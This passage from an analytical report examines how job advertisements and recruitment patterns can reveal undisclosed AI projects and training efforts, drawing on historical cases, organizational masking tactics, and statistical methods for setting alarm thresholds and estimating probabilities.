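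Later evidence supported the Russian reporters. Nearly four and a half years after the newspaper's report, an American indictment in February 2018 described the agency's operations in detail, and in 2023 the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin admitted that he had founded it. But the reporters could not have learned from the 2013 advertisements that the agency would interfere in the 2016 American election because, according to the indictment, it set up its department for American audiences in about April 2014. Even when an analyst correctly identifies a project from job advertisements, the organization can start a new one later.

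In May 2015 the activist group Transparency Toolkit published ICWATCH, a searchable collection of about 27,000 LinkedIn profiles of people who appeared to work in intelligence. Some of the profiles named secret surveillance programs, such as XKeyscore, which American analysts use to search intercepted internet traffic.

Edward Snowden had already revealed XKeyscore when he leaked classified documents in 2013. Before then, anyone who found the name on a profile could have inferred that a program or product existed, but probably not what it did. Researchers also learned from the documents which code names to search for. Unfamiliar names on the same profiles were leads, not proof of new programs, because a person might have listed commercial software or a minor internal tool.

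ICWATCH shows that people with security clearances sometimes describe secret work in public, so an analyst looking for covert state projects shouldn't assume that all government staff will obey an order to stay silent. But a useful clue is hard to recognize without a leak to explain it.

### What recruitment revealed about the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project shows that a project can recruit enormous numbers of people without its main target discovering it. At its peak it employed nearly 129,000 people, including construction workers and administrators as well as scientists, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Yet German physicists held captive in England were astonished by the news of Hiroshima, and some at first refused to believe it.

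The hiring was probably harder to notice because American war industries were recruiting millions of people and building factories across the country. A large plant with an unexplained purpose stood out less than it would have in peacetime. Most workers didn't know what they were helping to make, so a foreign agent who talked to one of them might have learned only about a particular machine or building.

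The Manhattan Project recorded more than 1,500 leaks, but that total alone doesn't show how many came from recruitment or whether any reached a foreign government. The Federation of American Scientists' *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* explains that Soviet agents penetrated the project, although an internal history written in 1944 claimed that investigators had prevented the loss of any substantial information. One of those agents, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which no job notice would have contained.

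Outsiders could still learn something from scientists' public behavior. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that this probably meant secret work on a bomb. Flyorov inferred the project's existence and purpose from public sources, but he could not tell how far it had progressed. His inference also depended on specialist knowledge, since most readers wouldn't have noticed that the papers had stopped.

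The table summarizes the cases. Lead times run from the reading to the confirmation shown, even where some facts were already public.

| Case | Signal and date | Inference | Later confirmation | Lead time | Error or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI chips | 21 vacancies, March 2026 | OpenAI is developing chips | Chip unveiled, June 2026 | 3.5 months; program public since October 2025 | Some jobs may be for later chips |
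| OpenAI device | 15 vacancies, March 2026 | Portable device with a camera and AI chip | Camera and battery in a July press report; nothing official | 4 months to the press report | Missed the moving parts; chip unconfirmed |
| OpenAI humanoid | Advertisements and hires, September 2025 | Probably a humanoid | Altman's statement, August 2026 | 11 months | Household clue did not match the first planned use |
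| DeepMind humanoid | Nine vacancies, March 2026 | DeepMind is building a humanoid | Models for a partner's humanoid, July 2026 | Nearly 5 months | Apparently wrong about who makes the body |
| DeepMind glasses | Two vacancies, March 2026 | Glasses with voice control | Google's demonstration, May 2025 | None | Project already public |
| Anthropic chips | No vacancies, March 2026 | No chip program | No dedicated team in April, according to one source | About 1 month | Out of date by August |
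| Apple car | Specialist hires, February 2015 | A secret car project | Cook's statement, June 2017 | 28 months | Apple never launched a car |
| Internet Research Agency | Advertisements, 2013 | Paid political commenting | US indictment, February 2018 | Nearly 4.5 years | American operation began later |
| ICWATCH | Profiles, May 2015 | Staff worked with named secret programs | Snowden's documents, from 2013 | None | Unknown code names stayed unexplained |
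| Manhattan Project | Missing fission papers, 1942 | Secret work on a bomb | Hiroshima, August 1945 | About 3 years | Revealed nothing about progress |

### Why successful readings are easier to find

Because of selection bias, the cases in the table make hiring signals look more reliable than they are. Journalists have more reason to retell the story of a job advertisement that exposed a secret than to revisit one that led nowhere, and projects that nobody noticed don't get written about.

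A made-up example shows how much selective reporting can inflate the apparent accuracy of hiring signals. Suppose that 20 out of 200 organizations have an undisclosed AI project. Analysts see a hiring signal at 10 of those 20, and at 18 of the other 180. Later articles mention nine of the ten correct readings but only one of the 18 false alarms. Someone who reads all the articles might conclude that hiring signals are right 90% of the time, when only 10 of the 28 signals, or about 36%, were right. The reader also couldn't tell from the articles that analysts missed half of the projects.

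Even in a complete record, some readings would have no known outcome. If Apple had cancelled its car before anyone at the company talked, outsiders might have classified the early reports as a false alarm. Signs of a covert state project could be misclassified in the same way if the project stays hidden. An analyst should therefore keep unconfirmed readings separate from those that later evidence has disproved.

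Inferences about Chinese infrastructure are particularly hard to check. If DeepSeek builds a data center in Inner Mongolia, where it advertised a vacancy, satellite photographs could confirm the construction but not the purpose. A new DeepSeek model would not show that the site was used for training, since the company could have trained it elsewhere. Until someone establishes what the site's chips were used for, the vacancy cannot be counted as either a correct signal of a training effort or a false alarm.

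Some readings of job postings are too vague to be proved wrong. In March 2026, Anthropic was advertising for a product manager to create entirely new categories of product, and almost any later launch would seem to confirm that it was planning something new. A prediction such as "Anthropic will announce a consumer device by the end of 2027" would be specific enough for another person to check.

A fair study would choose its organizations before looking at their hiring and keep those that turned out to show no signal. Analysts would record what was already public, then make dated predictions about whether a project exists, what it is for and whether it will succeed, with a probability for each. After a fixed period, other people would check the predictions against announcements, official records and reliable press reports. Denain and Hutcheson took a useful first step by publishing their readings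 before the outcomes were known, but they covered only four prominent companies, gave no probabilities and did not report how often earlier readings had been right. Analysts can use their results and the historical cases to learn what kinds of mistake to expect, but not to estimate how often such readings are right.

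## Judging how well an organization can hide its recruitment

Masking is anything an organization does to remove, blur or imitate hiring signals. It usually takes money or time, or drives away good applicants, and it often leaves traces of its own. When analysts find no sign of an undisclosed AI project, they need to ask which methods the organization could realistically have used and what traces each would have left.

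The selection bias that makes hiring signals look reliable probably also makes masking look less effective than it is. Most of the best-documented cases concern computer chips rather than AI models, but they are still informative because chip companies and AI developers both compete for a small number of specialists, many of whom know one another.

### Saying less in advertisements

An employer can keep advertising but leave out the revealing details. Sran found that American manufacturers did this after the 2016 trade-secret law. On average, advertisements for innovative jobs, such as mechanical engineering, became only about three percentage points less specific relative to those for jobs such as sales. That is roughly 15 words in a 500-word advertisement, enough to remove a sentence about a new product, and a few firms with something to hide may have cut much more. Some advertisements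 may instead have become vaguer because firms starting new work didn't yet know what it would involve, but a statistical check suggested that this was unlikely to account for the whole change.

Employers can also have a recruiter advertise without naming them. After the law, unnamed advertisements for innovative jobs became more common in industries that rely heavily on trade secrets than in other industries. But candidates can't tell whom they would be working for, and an experienced AI researcher with several offers may not bother to find out. The advertisement still has to describe the job, and if the job requires experience training a model on 10,000 chips, only a few employers could have placed it.

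In a 1988 directive, President Reagan warned that publicly available information can reveal the existence of secret activities. The directive concerned operations security, the practice of protecting unclassified details that could expose such activities. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the government, lists job postings in its public catalog of hackers' methods as a possible source of information about an organization's equipment. Agencies that take these warnings seriously are likely to remove the details an analyst would find most useful from their job postings.

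### Moving or buying a team

An organization that can staff a secret project with its own employees doesn't need to advertise the jobs. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret state project to build a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuits on chips. The electronics company Huawei helps coordinate the work and has sent its own employees to offices, factories and research centers across China. Huawei keeps the teams apart, so few people at the company know the project's full scope. Employees on semiconductor teams often sleep at work and may not go home during the week. Many AI researchers with other options would refuse these conditions.

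A state can also move whole teams between companies. In July 2026, a source told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned firm, was leading production of a less advanced type of lithography machine. The firm had taken in teams from two other Chinese companies, according to Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. It had no website and had disclosed nothing about its operations.

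Official records still contained some clues. Two state-owned shareholders had set up Aishengna in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), a lot for a company with no public business. Corporate and recruitment records also listed it at the same Shanghai address as one of the companies whose team it had absorbed. These clues would have justified a closer look, but they didn't reveal what the company did. A source explained that nearly three years after its founding.

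Private companies can acquire a team by buying its employer. OpenAI gained hardware designers this way when it bought io, but that deal was expensive and public. A smaller purchase could attract less attention, but several people may still change the employer on their profiles at about the same time, and the acquired company may stop selling its product.

### Can a large organization absorb a project?

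The absorption argument is that a large organization can staff a secret project without giving outsiders anything to notice. Suppose a company has 2,000 engineers and 10% leave each year, so it has to hire 200 a year to stay the same size. If it transfers 150 engineers to a secret project, it can replace them through its normal recruitment, with advertisements that describe their old jobs.

The argument holds only if the company does not quickly replace the 150 engineers it transferred. It already needs its usual 200 hires a year to replace people who leave. Replacing the transferred engineers within a year would raise hiring to 350, an increase of 75%. Spreading the replacements over three years would raise it to 250 a year. If the company instead left the jobs empty and ran its existing work with 7.5% fewer engineers, hiring would not rise.

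The table shows how the effect of a 150-person project depends on the size of the organization, assuming 10% of engineers leave each year.

| Engineers | Normal hires a year | If it replaces all 150 in one year | If it replaces them over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 170 (up 750%) | 70 a year (up 250%) |
| 2,000 | 200 | 350 (up 75%) | 250 a year (up 25%) |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2,150 (up 7.5%) | 2,050 a year (up 2.5%) |

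At the middle company, an analyst might well notice a 25% rise in hiring but would struggle to explain it. If each engineer independently had a 10% chance of leaving, the number of departures would typically differ from 200 by only about 13, so 50 extra hires would stand out. But turnover rates and budgets change. The company would also need 50 extra recruits if turnover rose from 10% to 12.5%, or if it decided to grow by 2.5%.

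Staffing a secret project with existing employees is harder when the project needs rare skills. If 30 of the 2,000 engineers have trained models on thousands of chips and the secret project needs 20 of them, the ten who remain may be too few to keep the company's announced models on schedule. The company would then have to accept delays or advertise for one of the skills that point most clearly to large-scale training. A retailer with 2,000 website engineers may have no such specialists to transfer.

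Absorption probably works best when an unannounced training effort follows a public one, because the developer can reuse the same team, as the makers of A.X K2 did. If the two efforts run at once, both need the same people.

Transfers can leave traces outside recruitment data. Researchers may stop publishing or speaking at conferences, and the products they used to work on may improve more slowly. Both also happen for ordinary reasons, such as a change of publication policy. An analyst who already has a list of a company's specialists can at least check whether those who have stopped publishing or speaking have complementary skills.

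A state can draw on more people than any company because it can transfer staff from universities, military laboratories and state-owned firms. Replacing 150 of them would hardly affect national hiring figures. But a state can transfer only the specialists it has, and a country with no experience of large training runs would have to train people or recruit abroad.

### Private approaches and hidden names

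Recruiters can avoid advertising by contacting candidates directly. China's lithography project needed people who understood the machines of ASML, a Dutch company and the only commercial maker of the most advanced type. Two ASML employees of Chinese nationality told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. Two people with knowledge of the project said former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen by early 2025. Recently retired, Chinese-born engineers were especially attractive because they had the knowledge but fewer professional ties.

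Such recruits are expensive. Government documents show that signing bonuses in China's wider drive for semiconductor experts started at 3 million to 5 million yuan, or about $420,000 to $700,000, and came with help buying a home. At the lower figure, bonuses for 150 people would cost about $63 million, not including salaries. Private approaches also create witnesses, since people who turn down an offer still know about it. An analyst or reporter may be able to find them.

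Besides recruiting discreetly, the project gave one veteran ASML engineer an identification card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the laboratory he recognized former colleagues who were also using aliases. The false names could keep workers from identifying strangers, but not people they had worked with for years. This account comes from anonymous sources, though a second person independently confirmed the false cards. The Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters.

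Even this project left public traces. A former head of light-source technology at ASML went to a research institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on the relevant light sources in 18 months. In March, a second institute, which had worked on the prototype's optics, advertised on its website "uncapped" salaries and grants of up to 4 million yuan for lithography researchers with doctorates. It apparently needed applicants badly enough to recruit publicly.

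An analyst who saw the offer could have inferred that the institute was expanding its lithography research, but not that a working prototype existed. China had openly sought its own chip industry, so the institute had reason to recruit whether or not there was a secret machine. Reuters first reported the prototype in December 2025, many months after its completion and about six years after the recruitment drive began.

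A private company can hide its staff with simpler methods. Safe Superintelligence is an AI start-up co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and investors valued it at $32 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the company discouraged its roughly 20 employees from naming it on LinkedIn. Calcalist, an Israeli news outlet, also found that employees did not list the company and that its Tel Aviv office had no sign.

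Safe Superintelligence is open about its existence and general purpose. Its website describes safe superintelligence as its one goal and one product, and mentions its offices. Its silence about its staff conceals who works there and what they specialize in, information that could help a rival guess the company's methods or poach its employees. A headcount based on employee profiles would therefore be far too low.

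When an organization stays silent, its employees get less public credit for their work, and candidates have a harder time finding out who their colleagues would be. A well-funded company with a famous founder can probably accept these drawbacks, because candidates already know about it. An obscure start-up would have more difficulty attracting people who can't look it up.

A larger team is also harder to keep secret. Suppose that each employee independently has a 5% chance of naming the employer on a public profile in a given year. The chance that nobody does so is about 36% for a team of 20 and less than one in 20,000 for a team of 200. A single profile may reveal only an unfamiliar company name, but an analyst can then look for the company's owner, address and other staff.

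### Recruiting through other companies

Taiwan has unusually detailed evidence on disguised employers because Chinese companies need government approval to operate there. *166 Investigations, 36 Convictions* (Edwards, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by the news site Rest of World. Over six years, Taiwanese investigators completed 166 cases against technology businesses that allegedly concealed ties to China. The reporters found court records for 36 of these cases, all of which ended in convictions for operating without approval. The number of convictions may be higher, since cases become public only after a judgment.

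A chip designer joined Blue Ocean Smart System in 2020 believing it was an American company. He was to work on an AI chip for $120,000 a year, about twice the industry average in Taiwan. He later noticed that he had never spoken to an American colleague, and that the people who received his code and designs in weekly meetings were all in Nanjing. Investigators raided the office in August 2021. They alleged that Blue Ocean was a front for a Nanjing company whose Chinese name differed from its own by one character.

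Other companies allegedly hid their recruitment in different ways. Prosecutors said that after Taiwan rejected an application from Gongjin Electronics, a Chinese maker of networking equipment, the company returned through a foreign investment structure with a Japanese representative. Investigators told the Taipei Times (2025) that the chipmaker SMIC set up a branch that posed as a Samoan company. Blanchard reports in *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers* that some Chinese firms open offices in secret or send headhunters to work with Taiwanese employment agencies. If an agency places the advertisement, outsiders may see only the agency's name.

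A front company has to pay its staff, so it needs a source of money. In the case against Pete Lau, head of the Chinese phone maker OnePlus, prosecutors allege that a Hong Kong shell firm was used to recruit more than 70 engineers. They traced NT$2.3 billion, about $70 million, to the Taiwanese operation, according to Outlook Business' *Taiwan Issues Arrest Warrant for OnePlus CEO Pete Lau*. Investigators with legal powers can follow such payments, but analysts who rely on public information usually can't.

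Fronts can last a long time. The OnePlus operation had allegedly been running since 2014, and the warrant for Lau became public only in November 2025. Blue Ocean lasted at least a year after hiring the chip designer. Neither period shows how quickly an analyst could have found the company from public sources, because investigators have not disclosed when they first became suspicious.

These cases also show that identifying a hidden employer is easier than establishing what it is doing. Prosecutors in Hsinchu, the center of Taiwan's chip industry, bring charges in about 70% of their cases involving unapproved Chinese operations but only about 20% of those involving stolen trade secrets. Showing that a company lacks a permit is simpler than proving theft, which requires evidence of what information was taken and who took it. An analyst looking for an undisclosed AI project could likewise discover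 who owns a laboratory without learning whether it is training a model.

The number of investigations also doesn't measure the number of covert projects. Hui He of the research firm Omdia argues that many of the companies may have wanted only to hire good engineers and sell products. The founder of the chip designer VeriSilicon said its raided office had employed no engineers and did only sales work. None of the 17 companies under investigation in the latest round, announced in August 2026, had yet been convicted, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan is investigating 17 Chinese firms for poaching its chip talent*.

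### Misleading advertisements

Blue Ocean apparently described the work truthfully and lied about the employer. An organization could also advertise under its own name for work it doesn't plan to do. Such a decoy is cheap to post, but real candidates will apply, and some will complain if they never hear back. No new hires will appear, so an analyst can test for decoys the same way as for ghost advertisements posted for ordinary reasons.

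A cover project would be more convincing because the hiring would be real. A government could, for example, announce a space program that needs experts in robotics and AI, then assign some of them to secret work. The drawbacks are that the public program would have to produce something and would lose some of its best people. The main clue would be that the program achieves too little for its staff and budget, but this would be weak evidence because delays are very common in large public projects.

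### Who can afford which methods

The table compares what an AI start-up, a large technology company and a state could probably do to hide their recruitment. The entries are judgments based on the costs above, because nobody has measured how often such organizations use each method.

| Method | Start-up | Large company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague or unnamed advertisements | Risky, because candidates may ignore an unknown employer | Easy when candidates are plentiful | Easy, but often unnecessary |
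| Internal transfer | Almost nobody to transfer | Cheap if it already has the specialists | Cheap if the country has the specialists |
| Private approaches | Practical for a small team with money | Easy | Easy at home, but riskier abroad |
| Buying or merging teams | Usually too expensive | Affordable, though large deals become public | Can order state-owned firms to merge teams |
| Front companies or contractors | Little reason to use them | Affordable, but managers risk prosecution | Affordable, but needs hidden funding |
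| Silence on profiles | Practical for a few dozen people | Difficult, because most staff already have profiles | Can enforce it by law |
| Misleading advertisements | Could ruin its reputation with recruits | Could damage a valuable reputation | Can fund a cover project |

Start-ups can keep their staff quiet but have few ways to hide growth. If a start-up of 20 people needs 150 more to train an AI model, it has to hire nearly all of them from outside, and their old employers will notice some of the departures. It could hire fewer people by giving part of the work to AI systems.

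An established AI company can usually hide recruitment best through internal transfers, which are legal, inexpensive and require no false statements. It has little reason to risk a scandal by creating a front company when it can assign existing staff to a secret product or an unannounced training effort. A lack of new job advertisements is therefore much weaker evidence against a hidden project at a large developer than at a small one.

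States can combine more methods than companies can, and only a state can issue official papers in a false name. But even states find secrecy harder to keep as a project grows. Thousands of engineers contributed to China's lithography effort, and several people close to it eventually spoke to reporters. A covert AI project with 150 carefully chosen citizens would have far fewer potential witnesses.

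### Does publicized monitoring teach organizations to hide?

If analysts explain which phrase in an advertisement exposed a project, the next organization can leave that phrase out. Critics worry that monitoring leads organizations to remove the evidence it relies on. For example, Twitter deleted references to its subscription platform, and information about China's main talent program disappeared.

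Defenders of monitoring reply that an organization that hides its recruitment will recruit more slowly and from a smaller pool. Sran found that manufacturers cut less detail from job postings where suitable workers were scarce, which supports this argument because it suggests that they thought vagueness would hurt their hiring too much there.

Publicity can also make recruits more cautious. After the raid on Blue Ocean, another small, obscure chip company approached the engineer who had worked there. He turned it down, decided to avoid companies that might have hidden Chinese investors, and later checked out an American firm before joining it. He is only one person, but a front company that loses candidates like him has to pay more or accept weaker ones. One veteran of Taiwan's industry said that Chinese companies often offered five times the local salary and that he had heard of offers ten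 times as high.

Publicity has not stopped the practice, however. CNA's *Taiwan probes 11 Chinese firms for illegal poaching of tech talent* reports that Taiwan investigated 11 Chinese companies in March 2025 and announced investigations of another 11 a year later. In August 2026, Taiwan searched 64 locations in an investigation of 17 companies, according to Reuters' *Taiwan investigates 17 Chinese firms for suspected poaching of high tech talent* (2026). Investigators described much the same disguises each time. Some companies evidently did not learn to hide better, or thought the risk worthwhile, but these figures would not include any that found a better disguise.

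The effect of publicity is also hard to separate from that of punishment. Taiwan raids companies and prosecutes managers, and since 2022 the theft of critical technology has carried a sentence of up to 12 years. Hui He believes Chinese poaching has slowed in the past three to five years, partly because Taiwan and the United States tightened their rules and partly because China now has more specialists of its own. Raids have fallen since 2021, when investigators searched 100 companies, but the investigators have not said whether this reflects fewer violations or less enforcement. An analyst who publishes a report about an advertisement can't penalize anyone, so publicity alone may encourage concealment without discouraging the project.

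The objection is strongest for unannounced training efforts at companies that recruit openly and have not thought much about what their advertisements reveal. They could easily remove a few details, and analysts would lose useful evidence. The objection is weaker for covert state projects, whose security officers probably already know that job notices can expose secrets. Monitoring can still make such a project more expensive by forcing it to keep approaching candidates privately or using false names or front companies.

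Analysts can limit the damage by saving copies of an organization's advertisements before publishing anything about them, so that later deletions can be detected. They can also publish a conclusion without identifying the exact phrase or pattern behind it. This would keep the signal useful for longer, but others could not check the reasoning, and a mistaken accusation would be harder to correct.

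## Turning a hiring signal into a probability

A burst of job advertisements might mean that an organization has begun an undisclosed AI project, but ordinary growth or chance could also produce one. To judge between these explanations, an analyst has to estimate how often such a burst would occur without a project and how common undisclosed AI projects are. The resulting probability depends heavily on these estimates.

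Suppose an analyst watches 300 organizations for unannounced training efforts and counts each one's job ads for the skills most specific to large-scale training. The inputs in the table are all assumptions, and nobody has measured them.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Organizations on the list | 300 |
| Average advertisements per organization | 4 a month |
| Alarm | 11 or more in one month |
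| Organizations that start an undisclosed effort | 3 a year, or 1% |
| Chance that an effort triggers an alarm | 60% |
| The same chance if the organization masks its hiring | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of a second signal, a power application | 10 |

### How many false alarms to expect

The baseline is the hiring pattern expected of an organization if it has started no new project, which here is four advertisements a month. The number will vary from month to month even if nothing changes. The simplest description of this variation is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently at a steady average rate. Its variance, a measure of spread, equals its mean, which is 4 here. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or 2.

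The threshold comes from a common rule that raises an alarm when a count is more than three standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the limit is 10, so the alarm starts at 11. Under the Poisson distribution, the chance of exceeding this limit is about 0.28%, compared with 0.135% under a bell curve, because advertisement counts can't fall below zero but can rise far above the average. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (2017) gives an example from disease surveillance with an average of 7.1 cases, where the rule raises false alarms 0.68% of the time, about five times the intended 0.135%.

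A false alarm is a hiring signal that appears when no undisclosed AI project exists. An analyst who checks monthly counts for 300 organizations checks 3,600 counts a year, so a 0.28% chance of a false alarm per count produces about 10 false alarms a year.

### Why advertisements cluster

An employer's job advertisements are rarely independent of one another. A manager who gets the budget for a new team may post all its vacancies in the same week. For example, the 21 chip vacancies that Denain and Hutcheson counted at OpenAI all belonged to one program. An employer that switches recruitment software can also repost every open vacancy on the same day. Classification errors come in batches too, for example when a company rewrites the standard introduction to its advertisements.

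Clustered counts have a variance larger than their mean, and statisticians often describe them with the negative binomial distribution. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014), a guide to software for disease surveillance, writes the variance as the mean multiplied by a number φ. If φ is 2, the organizations in the example still average four advertisements a month, but the chance of 11 or more rises to about 2.9%, and the analyst would get about 103 false alarms a year instead of 10.

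Some evidence suggests that real job counts behave this way. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that the numbers of jobs and bids on an online labor market were very uneven, and that the negative binomial fit them better than the Poisson. That market is for freelance work, so φ could be quite different for AI developers.

An analyst can estimate φ by dividing the variance of past monthly counts by their mean. With two years of data from one organization, the standard error is about 0.3 when the true value is 1. This is precise enough to distinguish a φ of 2 from a φ of 1, but not 1.3 from 1.

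When advertisements cluster, raising the threshold to 16 would cut false alarms to about eight a year, but it would also miss more projects. If a training effort lifts an organization's average to 11.5 advertisements in its busiest month, with the same clustering, the chance of an alarm is about 54% at a threshold of 11 and only 19% at 16. *Outbreak detection algorithms for seasonal disease data* points out that a higher threshold also delays alarms, particularly when an outbreak builds slowly.

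### Choosing a baseline

Public health agencies have long had to watch many series of counts at once. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2016) tested three versions of a system that covers more than 2,000 diseases in England and Wales. Each version estimates the trend and seasonal pattern from the previous five years of weekly counts. Each gives less weight to past spikes, since an old outbreak would otherwise make a new one look normal. The original version reduced that weight too much and relied on too few weeks, which set its baseline too low and caused too many false alarms.

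The choice of method greatly affects the false-alarm rate. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (Bédubourg and Le Strat, 2017) tested 21 methods on simulated data and found rates from 0.7% to 59.9%.

*A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* (Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine, 2023) describes what is probably the closest model for hiring data, a system applied to sick leave at 1,376 French companies. It estimates a separate baseline for each company and leaves out the latest 26 weeks, so that a surge in progress doesn't raise the baseline it is compared with. In one set of simulations, its false-alarm rate was close to the intended 2.5%, compared with about 17% for the established method it extends. It caught roughly half of the simulated surges of three standard deviations and nearly all of those of eight. Hiring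 could be harder to model than sick leave, which has strong and familiar seasonal patterns.

Separate levels matter because AI recruitment is so uneven. Li and colleagues found that companies that had attracted more AI staff in the past also attracted more later, by slightly more than a proportional amount in the United States and Europe. The effect was stronger in Southeast Asia, where a company with twice as many past AI recruits as another attracted about 2.4 times as many new ones. If 30 organizations on the list averaged 31 advertisements a month and the other 270 averaged one, the overall average would still be four. But the 30 large recruiters would set off the alarm nearly every month, while a small one could go from one advertisement to ten without setting it off.

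Hiring also varies by season. Many companies open vacancies when a new annual budget begins, and Chinese employers recruit graduates heavily in the autumn. An analyst can adjust for this by comparing each month's postings with those from the same month in earlier years, though a young company may not have enough history.

An industry-wide boom in AI hiring raises every company's count of AI job postings. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, US postings that mentioned AI were 134% above their February 2020 level at the end of 2025, while postings overall were 6% above it. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found a dip in US postings for AI development jobs in 2023 and a rising share since 2024. An analyst who used 2023 as the baseline would find unusual hiring at almost every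 company.

To correct for a boom, the analyst can scale an organization's baseline by the growth in advertisements at the other organizations on the list. If those advertisements rise by half, the expected number goes from four to six and the threshold rises from 11 to 14 or 15. But the correction can hide real projects if several rivals start training efforts at the same time and their hiring looks like a general boom.

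The table shows how many false alarms a threshold of 11 would produce if the analyst overlooked one of these problems. The calculations assume Poisson counts, except in the second row.

| What the analyst overlooks | False alarms a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Clustering that doubles the variance | 103 |
| A 50% industry-wide boom | 153 |
| Twice as many advertisements every January | 65 |
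| Thirty large recruiters among 270 small ones | 360 |

The analyst must also keep the definition of a relevant advertisement constant. Rathinam and Kinoshita counted 1.6 million AI development postings from January 2010 to February 2026, while their center's older, broader method found 80 million in the same data. Switching between two such definitions partway through a series would create a false boom or hide a real one. Changing data sources can have the same effect. *Measuring Vacancies* (2021) found that public employment services in Sweden and Denmark listed only about a quarter of the vacancies that employers reported in surveys.

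Very small counts cause a different problem. If an organization averages one relevant advertisement every ten months, the probability of two in the same month is only about 0.5%, so a second advertisement may look alarming. *Revisiting Non-Specific Syndromic Surveillance* (2021) handled this by treating every average below one as one. The system for England and Wales ignores a disease unless there have been at least five cases in four weeks, but Enki and colleagues add that a single case of certain dangerous diseases always needs investigation. Similarly, an advertisement from an unknown company for an engineer to manage 8,000 chips may deserve a closer look even if it triggers no statistical alarm.

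Monthly alarms are also poor at catching slow growth. An organization that goes from four advertisements a month to six has only about a 41% chance of reaching 11 in any month of the following year. But its yearly total would be around 72 instead of the expected 48, and under the Poisson model, chance alone would produce such a large excess much less than 1% of the time. Cusum (cumulative sum) methods add up small excesses in this way. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* found that in Western Australia, a negative binomial cusum gave fewer false alarms than simpler methods at the same sensitivity, but lost some of its advantage when fast detection mattered.

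### What an alarm means

Bayes' rule combines the strength of a signal with how common projects were to begin with. In the example, three organizations start an undisclosed training effort each year and 60% of efforts trigger an alarm, so the analyst can expect 1.8 true alarms a year on average. Under the Poisson model there are also about 10.2 false ones. The probability that an alarm is true is therefore:

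1.8 / (1.8 + 10.2) = 15%

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. It is the probability of the signal if the project exists, divided by its probability if the project does not. An organization without a project has about a 3.4% chance of at least one alarm in a year, so the likelihood ratio of an alarm is 60% divided by 3.4%, or about 18. Before the alarm, the odds of a project were 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 18 gives odds of 18 to 99, or a probability of about 15%.

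Such strong evidence still leaves a project unlikely for the same reason that an accurate classifier produces mostly false matches when its target is rare. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) shows the effect of rarity using a detector that correctly classifies 95% of AI-written essays and 95% of human-written ones. If 1% of all essays are AI-written, only 16% of the essays it flags are AI-written, compared with 95% if half of all essays are.

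Masking makes each alarm weaker evidence because it removes true alarms and leaves the false ones. If it cuts the chance of detection from 60% to 10%, the analyst can expect 0.3 true alarms a year, and the probability that an alarm is true falls to about 3%. Clustering lowers the probability even more by adding false alarms. With 103 false alarms a year and no masking, the probability is about 2%.

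| Organizations that start an effort each year | Poisson, no masking | Poisson, masking | Clustered, no masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 300 | 6% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 300 | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| 30 of 300 | 66% | 25% | 16% |

The bottom row may be more realistic for secret products and unannounced training efforts at established AI developers, because these companies nearly always have something in preparation. Learning that one of them has an undisclosed project is therefore less informative, and it is more useful to identify the project.

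For covert state projects, nobody knows which row applies. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, has tried to model such projects as part of a proposed international slowdown. Its *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, acknowledges that many of the group's members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the group remains substantially uncertain. An analyst's starting estimate is therefore a judgment, and anyone who disagrees should be able to substitute another and recalculate. A government laboratory may also be missing from the 300 organizations, in which case no threshold would help.

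### What silence means

The analyst can treat a year without an alarm the same way. The chance of no alarm is 40% if an organization has an undisclosed training effort and doesn't mask its hiring, compared with about 97% if it has no such effort. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.4, which lowers the starting estimate of 1% to about 0.4%.

With masking, 90% of projects trigger no alarm, so the likelihood ratio for silence is about 0.93 and the probability falls only from 1% to about 0.9%. The analyst usually won't know whether an organization masks its hiring. If half of the organizations with a project do so, silence lowers the probability to about 0.7%, and if there is a project, the chance that its hiring is masked rises from 50% to 69%.

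*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) analyzes a similar problem with AI-generated documents. If two of a document's 40 claims are false and a checker picks five at random, there is about a 76% chance that the checker misses both false claims and the document passes. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that the document is reliable.

A low probability for each organization can also be misleading when there are many organizations. On average, 1.2 of the three efforts that begin each year would trigger no alarm without masking, and 2.7 would trigger no alarm with it. The analyst could reasonably think that any particular organization that triggered no alarm has no project, and still expect that at least one such organization does.

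### Adding a second signal

A large training effort needs electricity, so the analyst might look for a power application, a request to a utility for a large new connection. Suppose that half of the organizations with an undisclosed training effort file one, compared with 5% of those without. The likelihood ratio is then 10. Of the 1.8 true alarms a year, 0.9 would come with an application, as would about 0.5 of the 10.2 false alarms. The probability of a training effort, given both an alarm and an application, would therefore be about 64%.

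This holds only if the two signals are independent, meaning that an organization whose hiring raises a false alarm is no more likely than others to apply for power. Ordinary expansion breaks this assumption, because a cloud company that gains customers needs more engineers and more electricity even if it has no secret project.

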